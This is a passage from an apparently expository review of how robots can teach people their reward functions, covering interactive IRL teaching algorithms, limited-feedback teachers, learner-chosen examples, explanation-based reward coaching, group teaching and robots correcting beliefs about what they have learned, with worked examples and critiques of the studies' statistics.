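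Narayan's results can't be used to decide between these arguments, because reward reasoners and imitators all had the same kind of teaching. Lee varied the teaching when he compared the loops, but he reported only its average effect. The gain was larger in the harder domain, but that is a difference between tasks, not between people.

Other researchers could reanalyze his data, but they would struggle to identify similar learners in each group because the open loop has no tests between lessons. They could use scores from the first domain as a rough measure of ability for the second, but the teaching has already influenced those scores. In the 2021 studies, the consistency of participants' scores across domains was also only 0.37, where 1 is perfect consistency.

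A new study could start by giving everyone the same short lesson and asking them to explain a few predictions. The researchers would classify people by these explanations, then randomly assign some of each kind to a fixed set and the rest to the full loop. About 150 people would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the average difference found in 2024. They would need about 600 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size in how much the full loop helps two equally common kinds of learner. Simulated groups of mixed ability are cheaper to study but can't replace this experiment, because the researchers decide in advance how the simulated learners learn.

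### Prior knowledge

Narayan suggests that robots should show erroneous examples to people who are familiar with autonomous systems and only optimal demonstrations to novices. She bases this on research in mathematics teaching, where she reports that erroneous examples tend to be most helpful to students with more prior knowledge. She didn't measure her own participants' prior knowledge, so for robots this is still a hypothesis.

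The evidence from mathematics isn't entirely clear either. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* (2026) concludes from earlier research that erroneous examples can help people learn rules when they already have suitable knowledge. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, 342 fourth- and fifth-grade students studied either correct examples alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Overall, the mixture made no difference to their knowledge or to how often they showed common misconceptions. The study suggests that incorrect examples might overwhelm students who know little, but describes who benefits most as unsettled.

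Correct worked examples may instead help beginners most. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* (2026) compared 57 people who studied worked examples with 58 who solved problems. The examples seemed to help by leading people to write better explanations, but this benefit shrank as prior knowledge increased and was not significant among those who knew the most. A robot's demonstration is much like a worked example, so beginners might need demonstrations first and benefit from wrong paths only later.

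It's not obvious what counts as prior knowledge in the robot's case. A student who knows a lot about decimals has already learned part of what a decimals lesson teaches, but an engineer who has worked with robots for years may know nothing about how this robot weighs mud against extra actions. Someone who has already passed the lesson on mud would be closer to the decimals student. They could explain what is wrong with a bad path through the mud, while someone who hasn't seen the lesson could only guess.

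The full loop already adapts somewhat to what people know, because it skips remedial teaching for anyone who passes the tests. But it shows every learner all the initial demonstrations, including those for trade-offs they may already understand. A short test before each lesson would let the robot skip those demonstrations too. It would also give researchers a direct measure of prior knowledge, so they could check whether beginners really gain more from the loop.

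## In what other ways can a teacher adapt to the learner?

In the full loop, the robot uses the paths people predict to estimate what they believe its reward weights are, then chooses the next demonstration or test based on that estimate. A teacher could also use different evidence, estimate something else about the learner, or change something other than the next demonstration or test. The table compares seven alternatives with the full loop.

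| Approach | What the teacher observes | What it models | What it changes | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Predicted paths | Belief about the weights | Demonstrations and tests | Person |
| All-seeing teacher | The learner's weights and way of learning | Effect of each demonstration | Next demonstration | Algorithm |
| Behavior-only teacher | Many paths from every start | The learner's behavior | Next demonstration | Algorithm |
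| Limited feedback | One path per round | The learner's weights and behavior | Next question and demonstration | Algorithm |
| Learner's questions | What the person asks | Belief about candidate rewards | Examples, some on request | Person |
| Reward coaching | Moves in a shared task | Which parts of the reward the person knows | Spoken explanation | Person |
| Group teaching | Each member's predicted paths | Individual or group belief | Demonstrations for everyone | Simulated people |
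| Robot reports its progress | Examples that people give the robot | What people think the robot has learned | What the robot reveals | Person |

### When the teacher can see the learner's weights

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with a teacher that knows everything about its learner. The learner is an IRL program that holds one set of reward weights at a time. It expects a mixture of paths, in which the paths that earn more under its weights are more probable. After each demonstration, it updates its weights:

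new weights = old weights + η × (feature counts of the demonstration − feature counts the learner expected).

The learning rate η controls how far the learner's weights move. The teacher knows η, the learner's weights and the target weights, so it can calculate what the learner's weights would be after each possible demonstration. It picks the demonstration that brings them closest to the target.

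The best demonstration depends on the learner's learning rate, η. Suppose a learner in the delivery domain has everything right except that it thinks mud has no penalty. Its weights are (0, 3.5, −1) and the target is (−3, 3.5, −1), so the squared distance is 9. The robot can demonstrate a detour that takes two extra actions to avoid a mud cell, or a clean route chosen over an equally long muddy one. Assume the learner considers only those two routes in each demonstration and ignores discounting. When η is 0.5, the detour is better, leaving a squared distance of 7.33, compared with 7.56 for the equal-length route. When η is 1, the equal-length route is better, leaving 6.25, compared with 7.59 for the detour. The detour lowers the mud weight but also raises the action weight, and at the higher learning rate the learner ends up thinking that actions earn points.

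Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed gap between the reward earned by the learner's behavior and that earned by the robot's. Halving the gap adds roughly a fixed number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the learner follows the update rule exactly, that its type of reward function can produce behavior close enough to the robot's, and that small changes in its weights cause only small changes in reward.

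At every step, the teacher must also have a demonstration that moves the learner almost straight toward the target. The detour above fails badly because it moves the action weight twice as far as the mud weight. Other things being equal, the permitted deviation is proportional to the fourth power of the gap ε, so halving ε makes the condition 16 times stricter. The deviation is also proportional to (1 − γ)¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10⁻²⁰, and without discounting, as in the delivery grid, the proof permits no deviation at all. Few real sets of demonstrations could meet this condition, but it is sufficient, not necessary, so the teacher can work without it.

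### When it can see only behavior

Kamalaruban and colleagues also built a teacher that doesn't know the learner's weights or how they change. It asks the learner to act several times from every possible start to estimate how the learner behaves. It then demonstrates the situation with the highest regret, meaning the largest gap between the learner's reward and the robot's. The convergence proof doesn't cover this teacher.

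Both teachers taught learners in a driving simulation with 40 lanes of eight types. The learners already knew how to avoid cars and stones, but had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a carpool lane. After every five demonstrations, the behavior-only teacher gave its learner five test drives in each lane, 200 in all. Averaged over ten runs, this learner improved much faster than one that saw random demonstrations. In the carpool lanes, it also did better than the all-seeing teacher's learner, because the behavior-only teacher targets the largest loss of reward, while the all-seeing teacher tries to get the weights right.

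But the behavior-only teacher could also get stuck. In another version, driving in the carpool lane earned a point, but lost five if police were present. A learner that only adds up separate features can't represent that exception. The teacher kept demonstrating the same type of lane even though the learner wasn't improving, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. The full loop can get stuck similarly when a learner keeps failing remedial tests.

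### One answer per round

Nobody would sit through 200 tests for every five demonstrations. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher one path from the learner per round. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Choose the start where the current estimate of the learner's behavior could be most seriously wrong, and ask the learner for a path from there.
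2. Use that path to revise the estimate of the learner's reward weights and behavior.
3. Demonstrate a path that the robot is likely to take but the learner is not.

In step 3, the teacher divides the probability that the robot would take a path by the estimated probability that the learner would, and picks the path with the highest ratio. If the robot is certain to take a path and the learner would take it one time in ten, the ratio is 10. Like the 2022 counterfactual scaffolding, this rule favors surprising demonstrations and doesn't limit how surprising they can be.

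The learner has changed since giving an answer several rounds ago, so the algorithm gives older answers less weight when choosing the next question. Each answer has 40 percent of the influence of the one after it, and 16 percent of the influence of one given two rounds later. The Carnegie Mellon particle filter doesn't discount old answers this way. It relies on later evidence, noise and occasional resets to outweigh them.

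Zayanov and colleagues tested the algorithm in a similar driving simulation, with 16 runs per teacher. The table shows the average number of rounds each teacher needed to reduce the learner's expected loss of reward to a given level.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Estimates the learner, asks random questions | 13 | 25 | 49 |
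| Treats old answers as if the learner never changed | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Full limited-feedback algorithm | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's behavior exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

At the strictest level, choosing questions carefully saved only three rounds over random ones, while estimating the learner and choosing demonstrations to suit it roughly halved the number of rounds. But a poor model of the learner can be worse than none, since the teacher that assumed a fixed learner did worse than random demonstrations at every level.

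The comparison did not include SCOT because an earlier study had found it no better than random demonstrations in this environment. So adapting to this kind of learner worked better than showing it a carefully chosen fixed set of demonstrations.

The simulated learner came closer to imitating the teacher than to reasoning about rewards. It adjusted its scores to make the demonstrated actions more probable, and it looked only one step ahead. The teacher's demonstrations still helped, even though the teacher assumed a learner that plans with a reward. This is mildly encouraging for teaching people who copy, but this learner saw exactly the same features as the teacher and never lost attention.

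### Why the guarantees don't carry over to people

The proof for the all-seeing teacher depends on an update rule that predicts exactly how a demonstration changes the learner, and nobody has such a rule for people. A person may remember earlier demonstrations and reinterpret them, or switch from copying to inferring a reward. Asking a person a question can also change what they think, which did not happen with the simulated learners.

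Zayanov and colleagues have no guarantee that the limited-feedback algorithm converges, even when the learner is also an algorithm, and they describe modeling human learners as an open problem. The simulated learner needed 46 questions and 46 demonstrations to reach the strictest level, while people in the full loop had a median of 22 interactions in the harder domain. This comparison is only rough, because the driving reward had eight features rather than three and the simulated learner started with random weights.

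The selection rules could still be useful without the guarantees. In the full loop, diagnostic tests check the components just taught. A robot could instead choose some tests whose answers would reveal the most about what the learner believes.

### Letting the learner ask

A teacher can also let people decide which gaps in their knowledge to fill. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) combined examples chosen by an AI teacher with an interface where people could pick a situation and ask what the robot would do there.

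Their illustration is a rescue robot that always puts out a fire first, then clears debris, picks up the patient and visits the hospital. One person might think it does the nearest job first, and another that it starts with the patient. The teacher represents such ideas as a list of candidate rewards, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after each example, much as Huang and colleagues did.

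Suppose the patient is next to the robot and the fire is far away. If the robot heads for the fire, this one example rules out both mistaken ideas. Someone who is sure the patient comes first might never ask about that situation, so Qian and Unhelkar didn't rely on questions alone. The teacher plans a sequence of examples with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences and explores the promising ones further.

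Each candidate is a shuffling of the true weights among the features. In the delivery domain this would give six candidates, but none would make a mud cell as bad as six actions, so the teacher couldn't represent a learner who greatly overestimates the penalty for mud. The method is better suited to people who rank the robot's priorities wrongly than to people who rank them correctly but get the amounts wrong.

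In experiments with people on three tasks, Qian and Unhelkar compared the combination with each of its parts. The combination improved people's knowledge of the robot more than teacher-chosen examples alone. They define knowledge as the share of situations in which a person knows the robot's next action, so unlike regret, it counts a harmless mistake the same as a serious one. They also conclude that interactive teaching can help people form an accurate idea of the robot sooner, and that people prefer it.

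The study supports giving people some control, but it doesn't show that they would know when to stop asking. People in Lee's study who had only read the reward weights were overconfident, and an equally overconfident owner might ask nothing.

### Explaining the missing part of the reward

The full loop shows the correct path after a mistake and leaves the person to work out why it is better. In 2019, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot say why. Their robot works alongside a person on a shared task and assumes that poor moves come from not knowing part of the reward. It coaches the person in four steps:

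1. For every combination of reward components, work out how someone who knew only those components would act.
2. Find the combination that best explains the person's moves.
3. Simulate the rest of the task for someone with that knowledge, then again with each missing component added.
4. If an interruption is worthwhile, explain the component that would improve the result most.

A person who kept sending the delivery robot through mud would hear that mud carries a penalty. But the method treats each component as either known or unknown, so it can't represent someone who knows about the penalty but overestimates it, or someone who imagines a reward that doesn't exist. The number of combinations of known and unknown components also doubles with each added component, from 8 with three components to 1,024 with ten.

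The formula printed for step 2 also seems too weak. It applies an exponential to likelihoods that are already between zero and one, which flattens the differences between them. If one of eight combinations fitted the person's moves perfectly and the others didn't fit at all, the correct one would score only 28 percent.

Tabrez and colleagues tested the coaching with 26 people from a university, who each solved a color version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The board had 36 squares, no row could repeat a color, and no block could touch another of the same color. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest them. Whenever someone was about to place a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot interrupted. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and told the other group which rule they would end up breaking.

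The game ended in failure for 8 of the 10 people who heard only the warning and for 2 of the 10 who also heard the reason. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and report no test for it, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ .02. The remaining six people made no mistakes that called for an interruption. People who heard reasons also rated the robot as more helpful than those who heard only warnings did (p < .009), but not significantly more intelligent (p = .225).

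The result is probably better evidence about trust than about learning the reward. Both groups heard the warning in time to change their move, but several people in the warning-only group said they hadn't believed it. One wrote, "I did not believe it as it did not give details." Everyone had learned both rules beforehand and solved practice puzzles to show they understood them. Their mistakes therefore more likely came from not looking ahead than from not knowing the rules, and the explanation may have helped by pointing out a consequence they had missed. Nobody played a new board without the robot afterward, so the study doesn't show whether the coaching had a lasting effect.

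A robot could add this kind of explanation to the full loop. After a learner makes a wrong prediction about mud, it could show both paths and say that avoiding one mud cell isn't worth four extra actions.

### Teaching a group

Some robots will have to teach several people at once. Jayaraman and colleagues imagine an emergency team that has just received a delivery robot after an earthquake and has no time for individual lessons. Everyone sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests, so the robot must decide whose beliefs to consider when choosing them.

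The robot can follow the belief of one member of a group, or it can combine the members' answers into a common belief or a joint belief. The common belief is what all members believe, and the joint belief is what at least one member believes. The robot tracks each of these two with a separate particle filter. To update the common belief, it multiplies the likelihoods from all the members' answers. To update the joint belief, it gives each particle the likelihood from the member whose answers fit that particle best.

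Suppose three people take the test in which the robot crosses mud to avoid four extra actions. Two answer correctly, and the third predicts the detour. With κ at 5 and correct answers counted, the likelihoods for the true mud weight of −3 are 1, 1 and 0.77. For a weight of −6, they are 0.71, 0.71 and 1.

| Mud weight | Common belief | Joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (true) | 1 × 1 × 0.77 = 0.77 | largest of the three = 1 |
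| −6 | 0.71 × 0.71 × 1 = 0.50 | largest of the three = 1 |

The common belief favors the true weight, as most of the group does. The joint belief gives equal probability to both weights, because each fits at least one person's answer.

Multiplying makes the common belief depend on the size of the group. If 30 people all answered correctly, the likelihood of −6 would fall from 0.71 to about 0.00003, though no individual would be any surer than before. If two people gave opposite answers, the product would favor weights on the boundary between those answers, which perhaps neither person believes in.

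Jayaraman and colleagues compared the strategies on simulated teams of naive and proficient learners, who started with the same knowledge but differed in how much they learned from each demonstration. Teaching based on individual beliefs left members with more even knowledge and worked particularly well when everyone was naive, but how long it took depended on who was in the team. Teaching based on group beliefs took a more consistent amount of time and suited mixed teams better, especially those with more proficient learners. The researchers therefore recommend it for mixed groups with limited time.

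No people took part, and the simulated team members couldn't talk to one another. In a real emergency team, someone who understood the robot would probably explain it to the rest.

### Correcting what people think the robot has learned

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), the person teaches the robot. The robot still has to correct the person's mistaken belief, in this case about how much of the reward the robot has already learned.

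In one example, several family members teach a household robot to set a table. If one person has taught it where the cup goes, another who wasn't there may waste time repeating the lesson. The robot therefore estimates what each person thinks it knows. Before that person's next lesson, it shows them two table arrangements and marks the one it prefers. It chooses a pair for which this preference agrees with what it has learned and rules out as many as possible of the beliefs the person wrongly thinks it might still hold.

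In one condition of the experiment, the robot chose its statement to correct the belief it attributed to the person. In another, a control that the 2024 study of the loops lacked, it summarized its own average belief without considering what the person thought. Both statements looked the same, so comparing these conditions isolates the benefit of modeling the person. A third condition had no statements. All 101 participants went through every condition, teaching for eight rounds in each and taking turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see.

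By the end, the robot's learned reward was closer to the true one with personalized statements than with summaries (by 0.24 standard deviations of the difference between conditions, p = .018) or no statements (0.30, p = .006). These measurements include what the robot learned from the simulated teacher. In the participants' own rounds, the robot's regret fell more with personalized statements than with no statements (0.24, p = .038), but the advantage over summaries was tiny and not significant (0.07, p = .476).

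The robot personalized its statements using a model in which people update their idea of what the robot knows exactly as its particle filter would, and take in every statement completely. People don't do this, so personalization may have helped less than it could have.
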